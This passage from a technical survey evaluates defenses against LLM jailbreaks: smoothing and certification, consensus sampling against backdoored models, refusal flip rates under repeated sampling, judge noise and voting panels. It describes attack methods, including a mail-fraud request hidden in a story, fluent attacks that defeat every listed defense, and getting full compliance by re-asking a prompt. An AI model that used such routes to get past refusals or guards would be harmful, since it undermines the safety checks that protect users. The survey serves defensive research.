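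Semantic smoothing was an attempt to stop fluent attacks. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) kept the vote but replaced random typos with rewrites by a language model, which might summarize the prompt, paraphrase it, translate it or correct its spelling. A small network learns which rewrite suits which input. Summaries worked best against fluent attacks because they can remove a fictional frame, though not reliably. One attack was a request for the steps of a mail fraud, presented as part of a story. The summary dropped the claim that crime is legal in the story's world but kept the story, the fraud and the instruction to begin with "Sure".

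This method has no certificate. SmoothLLM's proof relies on the number of characters changed in the attack string, and there is no comparable count for a paraphrase.

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) combine the two ideas in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*. They scramble each copy, then have a model rewrite it into normal text. They compare the approaches on Vicuna. PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo are attacks that produce fluent prompts. The last column gives accuracy on harmless instructions.

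| Defense | GCG succeeds | PAIR succeeds | AutoDAN-Turbo succeeds | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 98% | 80% | 38.1% |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 52% | 19.8% |
| Erase-and-check | 0% | 6% | 37% | 19.3% |
| Semantic smoothing, learned choice of rewrite | 2.2% | 22% | 44% | 35.4% |
| Disrupt-and-rectify, learned choice of rewrite | 0% | 20% | 38% | 36.7% |

Rewriting preserves most of the model's usefulness and stops many more PAIR attacks than random typos do. More than a third of the AutoDAN-Turbo prompts still succeed against every defense in the table. These attackers prepared their prompts without the defense in place, and attacks aimed at the defended model usually succeed more often.

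The guarantee in the title of Lin and colleagues is a theorem about votes in general. If the model refuses each altered copy with probability at least

½ + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N),

the vote refuses with probability at least 1 − ε. For ten copies and a 95% guarantee, the condition is a refusal probability of 0.89 per copy. This is correct for any kind of alteration, but it is a version of the jury theorem and doesn't establish that the model refuses copies of any particular jailbreak that often.

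### How many changed words a certificate can cover

Other work from 2026 certifies the vote itself, without assumptions about how brittle attacks are. Each voter sees a copy of the text with some tokens omitted. If an attacker changes r tokens, every copy that omits all of them is unaffected by the attack, so the attacker can influence only the remaining copies.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, apply this to a fine-tuned Llama 3 that receives a random 70% of the tokens in each copy. Their system abstains when the vote is too close. They report that the vote withstands, on average, any change to 14.6 tokens. That figure can't be right, because a single changed token appears in 70% of the copies, and an attacker who can influence 70% of the votes can overturn any majority. The error comes from a slip in the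 algebra. If ρ is the share of copies that omit every changed token, the proof requires the winning label to lead by more than 2 − 2ρ, but the printed theorem requires only a lead of more than 1 − 2ρ. For one changed token, ρ is 0.3, so the lead would have to exceed 1.4, but no lead can exceed 1.

According to the proof, which differs from the printed theorem, a certificate against one changed token requires copies that show less than half of the text, and a certificate against five changed tokens requires copies that show less than about 13%. Cheng and colleagues found that a model scored 67.9% on a general-knowledge exam when shown 70% of the tokens but 34.2% when shown only 10%, so a safety judgment based on so little text would often be a guess.

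Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) get a sounder but smaller result for a guard model that judges pictures with captions, in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*. They replace tokens at random, add noise to the picture and run the guard 10,000 times per input. On average, their certificates hold against about three appended tokens. If the attacker can change tokens anywhere in the text, the average falls to one token for a text-only certificate and a third of a token for one that also covers the picture. These averages come from 100 examples chosen because at least one method could certify something. Full certification took about 500 seconds per input on a high-end graphics processor.

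Even these certificates rely on a very low threshold for flagging. The system flags an input if the guard would classify more than 0.0046% of its altered copies as unsafe, or about one in 22,000. A majority threshold would certify less. The low threshold makes it hard for an attacker to remove a flag, but a harmless post also gets flagged if the guard wrongly classifies one in 20,000 of its altered copies as unsafe.

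Certifying a result by majority takes at least six votes, even when they are unanimous, and most of the examples so far use only five. Pratap and colleagues point out that even if all five agree, the usual 95% confidence interval for the winning label's true share of the votes extends below one half.

A smoothing certificate gives an operator a narrow guarantee. If a guard flags a request for bomb-making instructions, the certificate may guarantee that the guard will still flag the same request with three tokens of gibberish added at the end. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker's rewrite of the request as a scene in a novel, because that is a new input. The certified label can also be wrong. If the guard labels the novel scene safe in nearly every altered copy, a majority certificate would apply equally well to that wrong label.

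### Consensus sampling

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) instead assumes that some of the available models are safe, but that the operator doesn't know which. Under this assumption, an output that several models could plausibly have produced is safer than one that only a single model would produce.

The method takes k models (k no longer counts characters), a number s of models that the operator assumes to be safe, and a limit R on the number of tries. In each round it picks a model at random and lets it write an output. It then asks every model how likely it was to write exactly that output, and accepts the output with probability

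(average of the s smallest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities).

If R rounds pass without an acceptance, the method abstains and returns nothing.

Suppose three models, two of them assumed safe, give an output probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0. The two smallest probabilities average 0.2 and all three average 0.3, so the method accepts the output with probability 0.2/0.3, or 2/3. If the probabilities are instead 0, 0 and 0.9, the two smallest average zero, and the method never accepts the output. A single unsafe model therefore can't cause the method to accept an output that neither of the other models would produce, however high a probability the unsafe model gives that output.

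The bound on risk follows in two lines. A round draws a given output with a probability equal to the average over all k models. Multiplying by the acceptance probability leaves the average of the s smallest, which can't be larger than the average over the s safe models, whichever those are. Adding up all the unsafe outputs and all the rounds gives

P(unsafe output) ≤ R · (average risk of the s safest models).

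This holds for every prompt and every definition of "unsafe", and it doesn't require the models to err independently. However, the method abstains with probability (1 − Z)ᴿ, where Z is the chance that a single round produces an accepted output. Z depends on how much the safe models overlap. The overlap between two models is the sum, over all possible outputs, of the smaller of their two probabilities, so it is 1 for identical models and 0 for models with no output in common. If more than half of the models are safe, Z is at least the safe models' overlap divided by s. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 0.2, the method abstains with probability at most 0.9ᴿ. Guaranteeing an abstention rate below 10% therefore takes 22 rounds, and if Z is as low as 0.1, the risk after that many rounds can reach nine times the safe models' average. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other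 method offers a better trade-off between worst-case risk and abstention.

Two models' probability distributions barely overlap on long texts. Suppose two assistants both refuse a request, and the second gives each token of the first one's 40-token refusal half the probability that the first gave it. The second model's probability for the whole refusal is then about a trillionth of the first's. The method can therefore find almost no overlap between two safe models that agree completely on what to do.

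Labels are a better fit because there are only two possible outputs, so models that agree in substance also give the same output. Suppose three guard models judge a harmful request. Two are sound and call it safe with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.04, while the third has been tampered with and calls it safe with probability 0.90.

| Rule | Harmful request passes | No decision |
|---|---|---|
| One guard, picked at random | 32% | 0% |
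| Consensus sampling, R = 1 | 3.0% | 44% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 3 | 4.9% | 8.5% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 5 | 5.3% | 1.6% |
| Majority of the three guards | 5.3% | 0% |

When consensus sampling rarely abstains, it misses as often as a plain majority vote, which needs no probabilities. Consensus sampling is more useful for free text, where votes are hard to count, but the lack of overlap between the models' outputs limits it there.

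A further obstacle is that the operator needs the probability that each model assigns to another model's output, which a service that returns only text doesn't provide. For a guard, the score for its "safe" and "unsafe" tokens is enough. A chat assistant's probability of refusing is the total over every possible wording of a refusal, so the operator would have to estimate it from repeated samples, and the theorem doesn't cover the error in that estimate.

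### Removing the abstentions

*Reliable Consensus Sampling* is a variant that always returns something, introduced in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025). It runs the same R rounds but remembers the rejected outputs. If every round fails, it shortlists up to s outputs with the highest acceptance probabilities. From these it returns the one with the largest total when it adds up each output's k − s highest probabilities. The bound on risk gains a term:

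P(unsafe output) ≤ R · (average risk of the safe models) + (1 − Z)ᴿ · ρ,

where ρ is now the chance that the fallback returns something unsafe. The paper treats the new term as negligible because (1 − Z)ᴿ shrinks as R grows. With Z at 0.1 and five rounds, however, it is 0.59 · ρ.

The fallback can also return an output that consensus sampling would never accept. Suppose that, with the same three models, two rounds produce the two outputs from the earlier example, one with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0 and the other with 0, 0 and 0.9. The method happens to reject the first and always rejects the second. Both are on the shortlist, and with k − s = 1 the fallback compares only their highest probabilities, 0.5 and 0.9, so it returns the second.

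In simulations with a minority of unsafe models, abstentions fell from 71.8% of runs to zero. Most of the former abstentions became responses from safe models, which raised the reported "safe rate", the share of runs that ended with such a response, from 20.4% to 82.9%. The share that ended with a response from an unsafe model also more than doubled, from 7.8% to 17.1% (calculated by subtracting the safe rate and abstentions from 100%). The safe rate alone doesn't show this increase because abstentions and unsafe responses both lower it equally.

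An operator who uses consensus sampling for refusals has to decide how to handle an abstention. Treating it as a refusal keeps the bound on misses. But if the third guard in the example also flags harmless requests with probability 0.90, a single round abstains on 44% of them too, and each of these abstentions becomes a false alarm. Letting the request through avoids these false alarms but gives up the bound. Sending the request to a person or a stronger model keeps the bound only if that reviewer makes no mistakes.

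The bound is relative to the safe models' own risk on the given prompt, whatever the operator chooses. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker has planted in a minority of the models, than against jailbreaks, because some jailbreaks work on many models at once. If a prompt gets the two sound guards to call a harmful request safe 60% of the time, the theorem allows a miss rate of up to 60% after one round and gives no useful bound after two.

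## Experiments that resample one model

The bounds for smoothing and consensus sampling depend on how often a model decides wrongly on a particular prompt. The direct way to measure this is to send the same prompt many times and record each decision. Several researchers have done this for refusals and harm labels, mostly to see how often the decision changes. Far fewer have checked whether a vote over the repeated decisions is right more often than a single decision.

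### How often refusals flip

The most detailed study of refusals is Larsen's (December 2025, revised October 2026). Larsen sent 876 harmful prompts from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. The prompts are plain requests with no jailbreak added. Each model answered each prompt under 20 settings, with five seeds at each of four temperatures between 0 and 1. A judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labeled each of the 70,080 replies "refuse", "comply" or "partial" (limited help with caveats). The flip rate is the share of prompts whose replies did not all get the same label.

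| Model | Flip rate, all 20 settings | Five seeds at temperature 0 | Five seeds at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% |

Most prompts that flipped still had a clear majority. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies agree, and only 6.7% to 12.0% of prompts were unstable, depending on the model.

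Instability was concentrated in requests for copyrighted material. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and found that 89% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, compared with 22% of the 118 requests about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. One request for a copyrighted passage drew ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full ones. Larsen attributes this to the models' uncertainty about whether reproducing such text is harmful at all. An operator who worries mainly about self-harm or weapons can't assume that the overall flip rate applies to those topics.

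Some of the instability lets users get a full answer by repeating the prompt. In 454 combinations of prompt and model, at least one of the 20 replies complied fully. For half of these, the expected number of tries before the first full answer was two or fewer.

Larsen also measured how well a single reply represents a model's usual behavior. For Llama 3.1 8B, with the larger Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, the label of one random reply matched the most common label among all 20 replies 92.5% of the time. The most common label among three replies matched 95.1% of the time, and among ten replies 97.8%. When the temperature was fixed and the reference was the most common label across the five seeds, a single reply matched 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. These figures are somewhat inflated because the sampled reply is one of those used to set the reference. If a model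 refuses three times and complies twice, a randomly chosen reply has a 60% chance of matching the majority, even if the model is equally likely to refuse or comply.

The revised paper replaces its recommendation of three replies per prompt with one that depends on temperature, although its conclusion still gives three as the minimum. To match the reference more than 97% of the time, an evaluator needs one reply at temperature 0, three at 0.3, and ten when mixing temperatures. At 0.7 and above, three replies don't reach that rate, and Larsen recommends using all five. But the reference at those temperatures is based on the same five replies, so using all five always matches it, and the data don't show how many are enough.

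The reference that Larsen calls "ground truth" is only the model's own most common label. A model that complied with all 876 harmful prompts every time would have a flip rate of zero and match its reference perfectly. Refusing is the right response to nearly all of these prompts, so Larsen could also have tested correctness by comparing how often a vote refuses with how often a single reply does. The paper doesn't report that comparison.

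### Flips that come from the labeling

In Larsen's study, a change from "refuse" to "partial" counts as a flip, even if neither reply contains anything dangerous. The average flip rate falls from 24.9% to 17.8% if "partial" is treated as compliance, and to 11.4% if it is treated as refusal. The 11.4% figure means that about one prompt in nine drew full compliance in some runs but not in others.

The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, also adds noise, because it ran at its default temperature of 1 and could label the same reply differently. To isolate this effect, Larsen looked at prompts where a model's five replies at temperature 0 were exactly the same. Qwen 2.5 had 154 such prompts, and the judge gave mixed labels on nine of them. The judge alone therefore caused at least nine of the 81 flips that Larsen counted for Qwen 2.5 at temperature 0. If it gave mixed labels at the same rate on the other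 prompts, it would account for about 51 of the 81, though prompts with identical replies may not be typical. For Llama, the judge gave mixed labels on only one of 643 such prompts.

The two judges also disagreed with each other on 11% of the replies they both labeled. When Larsen kept only the replies they agreed on, the flip rate for those two models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Judge noise may not explain the whole drop, because judges tend to disagree on replies that really are borderline.

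### A hundred runs per prompt

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, measured how often models fail rather than how often they flip, so the measure includes prompts that a model fails in every run. Broadwater ran 90 prompts from 18 risk categories up to 100 times each on GPT-4o and three open models. At temperature 0, Gemma 3N E4B failed in 19.5% of its replies and GPT-OSS-20B in 7.8%. A conventional test with three runs per prompt had given the two models similar scores, 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1.

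Broadwater concludes that shallow testing hides differences between models. But extra runs can't explain the whole gap. The average of three runs is an unbiased estimate of the average of a hundred, and the label rates from the hundred runs imply scores of about 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS. With 270 replies per model, chance would not normally raise Gemma's score from 0.88 to 0.98. Something besides the number of runs must have differed between the two tests. Repeated runs are still needed to distinguish prompts that always fail from those that fail occasionally.

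The two models also failed in different ways. Most of GPT-OSS's failures were gibberish, and only 1.3% of its replies were harmful, compared with 5.4% of Gemma's. Most of Gemma's failures were replies that never explicitly refused, which counted as failures under the judge's instructions even when they gave no harmful help. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.8 lowered GPT-OSS's failure rate from about 8% to 3% and made little difference to the other models, so temperature 0, the most repeatable setting, is not always the safest.

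### The limits of temperature zero

Setting a judge model's temperature to 0, which is meant to remove random sampling, only partly stops its verdicts from flipping between runs, and some operators never do it. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined aisev, an open-source safety evaluation tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The tool didn't set a temperature for its judge, so the provider's default of 1.0 applied. Over 20 identical runs, the pass-or-fail verdict on some borderline items split almost evenly. At temperature 0, the verdicts on one or two of seven borderline items still changed between runs, even with an additional setting that forces the model to pick its most likely token.

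In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) found similar instability in judges that read a record of an AI agent's actions and a written safety policy, then call the actions safe or unsafe. They ran each judge three times per record at temperature 0 and counted how often two runs disagreed. The rate was 0.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.1% for Gemini 3 Flash, 5.0% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 6.8% for GPT-5.4-mini. A much larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, had a rate of 6.3%, so size alone did not make a judge stable.

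Judges of ordinary text behave similarly. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Users can't set the temperature below 1 on some newer models, including the GPT-5 models that *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) used to grade students' programming work. Tamba notes that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer have a temperature setting.

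The changes that remain at temperature 0 probably come from rounding, which varies with batch size. Larsen's data suggest that rounding changes the wording of a reply far more often than it changes the decision. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies at temperature 0 for only 17.6% of prompts, but at most 9.2% of its decisions flipped.

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) isolated this effect by sending three small models the same prompts individually and in batches, always with greedy decoding. An automatic scorer found that safety labels changed in 0.51% of comparisons, and labels on ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions in 0.14%. One person then reviewed 63 of the apparent changes and found that only 17 were real changes in behavior. Most of the others were reworded refusals that the scorer had mislabeled. The corrected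 flip rate was about 0.16%.

A larger run with 15 models gave uncorrected rates between 0% and 2.39%, and safety labels were no more likely to change than other labels. The models whose wording changed most under batching also had the most refusal flips. An operator can therefore look for fragile models by comparing raw text before labeling anything.

The serving program vLLM can remove this source of flips with a mode that keeps the order of arithmetic the same for any batch size. Kadadekar reran 55 suspicious cases in both modes. In the normal mode 22 labels changed, and in the fixed-order mode no labels or characters changed. Fixed-order arithmetic makes the greedy decision repeatable without extra votes, even when that decision is wrong.

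### Why the rates range from 0.16% to 28%

| Study | What the runs differ in | Runs compared | Share that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larsen | temperature and seed | 20 | 18–28% of prompts |
| Larsen | seed, at temperature 1 | 5 | 13–24% of prompts |
| Larsen | nothing but rounding and judge noise | 5 | 5–12% of prompts |
| Weng and colleagues | nothing intended | 2 | 0.7–6.8% of pairs |
| Kadadekar | batch size only | 2 | 0.16% after review |

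Much of the spread in flip rates comes from the number of runs. Suppose a model gives its less common decision on a certain prompt 5% of the time. The chance that its runs don't all agree is then 9.5% with two runs, 23% with five, and 64% with twenty. The model is equally unreliable in each case, so a flip rate is hard to interpret without knowing the number of runs.

Larsen's widest comparison also mixes temperatures, which few deployed systems do. For a chatbot that always runs at temperature 1, the figures from five seeds at that temperature better reflect what users see. Kadadekar's models did not sample tokens randomly, so their answers could flip only where two tokens were nearly tied.

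The choice of inputs also matters. Tamba selected borderline items. Human annotators had found about a tenth of the records in Weng and colleagues' main collection ambiguous, but the experimenters drew half of their sample from such records so that they could study them separately. Kadadekar used standard test prompts, most of which are not close calls for the model.

Labeling explains part of the remaining difference. Kadadekar's manual review removed about three quarters of the apparent flips it covered, and nobody has reviewed Larsen's flips in the same way. Kadadekar's correction depends on one reviewer's judgment and applies to models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. The two results are therefore compatible. Rounding alone rarely changes a refusal, while random sampling at a normal temperature changes many, mostly on prompts where the right answer is debatable.

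### How much a stable model can gain

A vote can improve on a single decision only on inputs where the two differ. If they differ on 5% of inputs, voting can raise accuracy by at most five percentage points, and only if every change is a correction. It can also lower accuracy by as much.

Voting can improve accuracy only on prompts where a single reply differs from the majority, so the rate of such differences limits the gain, even in studies that never checked which decisions were right. In Larsen's study, a single reply from Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 0 differed from the five-reply majority on 1.3% of prompts, so voting could add no more than 1.3 points. At temperature 1 the limit is 9.7 points. For Weng and colleagues' judges, the limit for a vote over three runs is half the rate at which two runs disagree, because when three yes-or-no verdicts split two to one, two of the three pairs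 disagree but only one of the three verdicts differs from the majority. That limit is 3.4 points for GPT-5.4-mini, about three for GPT-5.6-sol and a third of a point for Claude Haiku 4.5.

The cap doesn't cover errors that a judge makes every time. Weng and colleagues describe a record in which an agent correctly refused a clearly illegal request, but a judge wrongly called the record unsafe in all three runs. The verdict changed to "safe" when the experimenters moved an irrelevant exception clause to the front of the policy. Moving exceptions flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the normal rate of disagreement between runs. Rerunning the judge with one version of the policy can't reveal such errors. A vote over several wordings might, and Weng and colleagues list that as future work.

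### Votes on safety-related questions

Few studies directly test whether self-consistency makes refusals or harm labels more accurate. Two studies come close, but their models answer multiple-choice questions about risky matters rather than deciding whether to refuse a request or flag a text.

*SafeLawBench* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 24,860 questions about legal safety, covering subjects such as domestic violence, privacy and consumer rights under the laws of mainland China and Hong Kong. It compared a majority vote over repeated answers with a single answer under the same settings. With voting, average accuracy rose for 18 models and fell for one, Vicuna-13B, by 0.6 points. GPT-4o gained 0.8 points to reach 81.2%, and Llama-3.1-70B gained 2.4 points to reach 76.6%. Models that already gave consistent answers, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, barely changed, as expected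 from the cap on gains.

Vicuna-7B gained the most, although it answered only 45% of questions correctly when sampled once. When a question has several options, the right one can win a vote with less than half of the samples, as long as the wrong answers are spread out. A guard model that chooses between "safe" and "unsafe" needs the right label in more than half of its samples, so it may not see the same gains.

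Cao and colleagues' figures also partly conflict. In their consistency test, GPT-4o got at least three of five answers right on 82.8% of questions. Three of five is a majority, so a vote over those answers would have scored at least 82.8%, but they report 81.2%. The vote may have used a different set of answers. The direction of the result is plausible, but its size is uncertain, and the models are all old now.

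The other study, *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), separates dangerous mistakes from harmless ones on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist marked the wrong options that could cause a patient serious harm or delay if a doctor acted on them. Eight models answered each question once with greedy decoding and then by majority vote over 20 samples, except for two costly DeepSeek models, which used five and three samples.

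The models answered under three conditions: with no supporting text, with a clinician's explanation that had one distracting sentence added, and with passages from a radiology reference site.

| Supporting text | Accuracy, greedy | Accuracy, vote | High-risk errors, greedy | High-risk errors, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3% | 80.0% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with a distraction | 94.5% | 94.6% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
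| Reference passages | 80.8% | 81.2% | 7.4% | 6.9% |

A drop of 0.3 points on 200 questions is less than one question per model. The rate of the most serious errors, where the chosen option directly supports an unsafe diagnosis or recommendation, stayed at 1.1% in two conditions and fell from 0.3% to 0.2% in the third.

Voting did so little because the models made many of their high-risk errors in nearly every sample, so more samples would not have corrected them. Without supporting text, the models gave a dangerous wrong answer with high agreement between samples on 6.9% of questions, which is three quarters of the high-risk errors left after voting. Better information helped much more. Across a larger group of 34 models, a clinician's explanation without the distraction reduced high-risk errors from 12.0% to 2.6%, although the clinician knew the right answer and no real system could count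 on having such a text.

Wind and colleagues compare voting with a single greedy answer, which is harder to beat than the single random answer Cao and colleagues use, because greedy decoding already avoids the unlucky draws that a vote is meant to correct. This may partly explain why Wind and colleagues found almost no gain while Cao and colleagues found gains of a point or two.

### Votes on other tasks

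Yes-or-no labeling is the non-safety task closest in form to a guard model's decision. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) asked three open models whether short summaries were consistent with their source articles. They ran each model three times and compared its labels with human labels. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on consistent summaries and the accuracy on inconsistent ones.

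| Judge | One sampled run | Majority of three runs | Sampling turned off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

The vote beat both alternatives for every model. Greedy decoding made the labels repeatable but was slightly less accurate than an average sampled run, so a judge at temperature 0 doesn't always return the answer a vote would give. This is the best evidence that voting can improve accuracy in a way that temperature 0 can't. The gains are still far smaller than independent runs would give. If DeepSeek-R1's three runs had erred independently, and equally often on both kinds of summary, a majority vote would have reached about 78% instead of 72.3%.

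Llama, the least consistent judge, gained about as much from voting as DeepSeek-R1, whose repeated judgments agreed far more often. Voting can change more decisions when a judge is inconsistent, but those changes are not always improvements.

Voting made a right answer less likely on most of the science questions in Bahuguna's August 2026 study, both for Qwen 2.5 7B, the small model described earlier, and for Llama 3 8B, which did worse on 65.7% of the questions. Llama's average accuracy still rose from 27.3% to 31.3%. Most of the losses were small, while accuracy on a few questions rose by up to 70 percentage points. On the 151 of 198 questions that Bahuguna had set aside to confirm the pattern, voting left Qwen's average accuracy unchanged at 31.8%.

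Both models scored close to chance on these four-option questions, whose wrong options were designed to be tempting. Small chat models refuse most plainly harmful requests, so voting should make results worse on a much smaller share of those requests. The risk is in the minority of prompts that a model usually gets wrong, as in the earlier example of easy and hard prompts.

Bahuguna also examined where the differences between samples arise. When a sample from Qwen disagreed with the model's most common answer, the model typically assigned the chosen letter just as high a probability. The median odds in favor of the chosen letter over the next best were at least 780 million to one when the model wrote it. The reasoning before the letter had apparently already determined the answer. If harm labels work the same way, resampling only the final word, "safe" or "unsafe", after one chain of reasoning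 would keep producing the same vote. To get votes that can differ, an operator would have to generate and pay for new reasoning each time.

### Tests on frontier models

No published test appears to score repeated-sample voting on refusals or harm labels for a frontier model of 2026. The closest is Weng and colleagues' test of GPT-5.6-sol, which used the majority of three verdicts as a reference point but didn't check whether that majority was right more often than a single verdict. Larsen used models with at most 12 billion parameters, Kadadekar used even smaller ones, and Cao and colleagues used models from 2025 and earlier.

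This question has become more practical as some developers withdraw the temperature setting. An operator who can run a judge at temperature 0 already gets most of the available stability from one run, and Haldar and Hockenmaier's results suggest that voting would then add between one and three points on a yes-or-no label. With a model that always samples, such as Claude Opus 4.8, an operator who doesn't use voting has to rely on one random run. In that situation, voting had the most room to improve the results of Larsen's small models, but also the most room to turn a frequent error into a consistent one.

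## Experiments with panels of different models

Resampling can't correct a mistake that a model makes in nearly every run, but a panel of different models might, because another model may get that input right. The gain depends on how often the models are wrong on the same inputs. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured this, although mostly on tasks other than judging harm.

### Nine voters for German tweets

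The system in *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* came first on all four tasks of a competition to classify tweets from a German right-wing extremist network. Two tasks had yes-or-no labels, one for calls to action and one for criminal defamation. The other two had four classes for attacks on the democratic order and six for violent content.

In each task, between 87% and 97% of the training tweets belong to a single harmless class, so a system that called every tweet harmless would look accurate. The competition therefore used macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all the classes, so that a class with 27 training tweets counts as much as one with nearly 16,000. The F1 score for a class combines the share of the system's assignments to that class that are correct with the share of the class's tweets that the system found.

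The designers trained voters from five base models, which ranged from 7 to 128 billion parameters. Some voters learned to write out the label, and others predicted it from the model's internal state through an added layer. The training data also varied. Generalists learned all four tasks, specialists learned one, and a third kind learned only from tweets outside the harmless class, to get better at telling the rare classes apart. Each panel combined three of these recipes, with three voters per recipe.

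| Task | Nine voters, hidden test | Ensemble, cross-validation | Best single model, cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to action | 89.6 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| Attacks on the democratic order | 71.6 | 71.7 | 68.2 |
| Violence | 54.8 | 57.2 | 54.3 |
| Defamation | 83.0 | 81.9–82.1 | 81.5 |

The paper gives no single-model score on the hidden test. It compares ensembles with single models only in cross-validation, where models judge tweets they did not train on. There the ensembles beat the best single model by between half a point and 3.5 points. This comparison is rough because the cross-validated ensembles cast three votes per tweet instead of nine, and because the designers used the same score to choose among many possible combinations, which inflates the scores of the ones they chose. On the violence task, the ensemble with the highest cross-validation score, 66.3, scored only 51.1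 on the hidden test.

Fine-tuning the voting models improved scores far more than combining them did. Depending on the task, the largest model scored 7 to 36 points higher with fine-tuning than with the best prompt an automatic search found.

The designers call error independence the decisive factor, but they measured how often the voters agreed, not how often they were wrong together. Agreement was lowest on the democratic-order task, where Krippendorff's alpha (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance) was 0.14, compared with 0.83 for calls to action. Much of that disagreement comes from three of the task's nine voters, which had never been shown the harmless class and can't choose it. That class covers about 87% of the training tweets, so these three are bound to disagree with the other six most of the time.

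Such voters can help or hurt, depending on whether they are right often enough when they disagree with the others. In the winning panel, the first six voters were unanimous on about nine tweets in ten, and the last three could change the result only where the six were split. In those cases they mostly moved tweets out of the harmless class, and removing them lowered the cross-validation score by 8.3 points. An earlier version built on smaller models used the same idea but flagged too many tweets. It scored 64.4 on the hidden test, below the 66.9 of a six-voter panel with no such specialists.

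*JurEE Not Judges* (Nasrabadi, 2024) describes an older ensemble for harm detection that uses probabilities instead of votes. It is a filter for a bank's chatbot, and it gives each message a probability for each of six categories, such as attacks on the system or signs that a customer is vulnerable. Its risk score is the highest probability among the five unwanted categories, so it works much like the one-flag rule. On 2,175 test messages, it had an F1 score of 0.92, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, prompted as judges, scored between 0.54 and 0.61.

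That baseline is weak because the two GPT models had no training on the bank's categories. Two examples per category raised GPT-3.5 from 0.54 to 0.67. Nasrabadi also tested whether separate specialists were worth having. Six separate small models scored 0.89, while a single model of the same type that handled all six categories scored 0.88 and a slightly larger one scored 0.91. The six models took 89 seconds to process the test set, and the single small one took less than three. As with the German tweets, nearly all of the improvement came from training on the right data.

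### Seven judges and their definitions of harm

In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) collected 563,216 replies from 16 chat models, mostly to adversarial prompts, and had seven judges label each reply harmful or safe. Two judges were versions of LlamaGuard, Meta's guard model. The other five were general-purpose models given written instructions, mostly taken from existing safety benchmarks. The seven agreed only weakly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.232.

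Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. For two judges, let pₒ be the share of items on which they agree. Let pₑ be the share on which they would agree if each kept its own flag rate but flagged items at random. Then Cohen's kappa is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Suppose two judges each flag 10% of replies. By chance alone they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of replies. If they actually agree on 86%, kappa is (0.86 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.22. Despite the 86% agreement, the two judges have only 3% of replies in common among those they flag, so each confirms just three in ten of the other's flags. Fleiss' kappa extends this measure to larger panels by averaging agreement over all pairs of judges and calculating chance agreement from the pooled labels.

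In two pairs of judges, agreement depended more on the written definition of harm than on the model that applied it. Two judges that ran on the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, at temperature zero but with different instructions had a kappa of 0.033, barely above chance. Two others that ran on different companies' models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a kappa of 0.668.

The definitions also lead to very different flag rates. On a separate set of 42,899 replies from four newer models, LlamaGuard 4 flagged 3.5% as harmful and one of the Claude Haiku judges flagged 25.1%.

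Suppose a user asks how a famous poisoner avoided detection, and a model answers with facts found in any encyclopedia. A judge told to check whether the model went along with a suspicious request may flag the reply. A judge given a list of dangerous categories may pass it, because the reply doesn't teach anyone to make a poison. If four of the seven judges use the first definition, a majority flags the reply, and replacing one of those four with a judge that uses the second reverses the decision. Adding judges would only determine which definition most of the panel uses. The operator has to define harm before a vote can be right or wrong.

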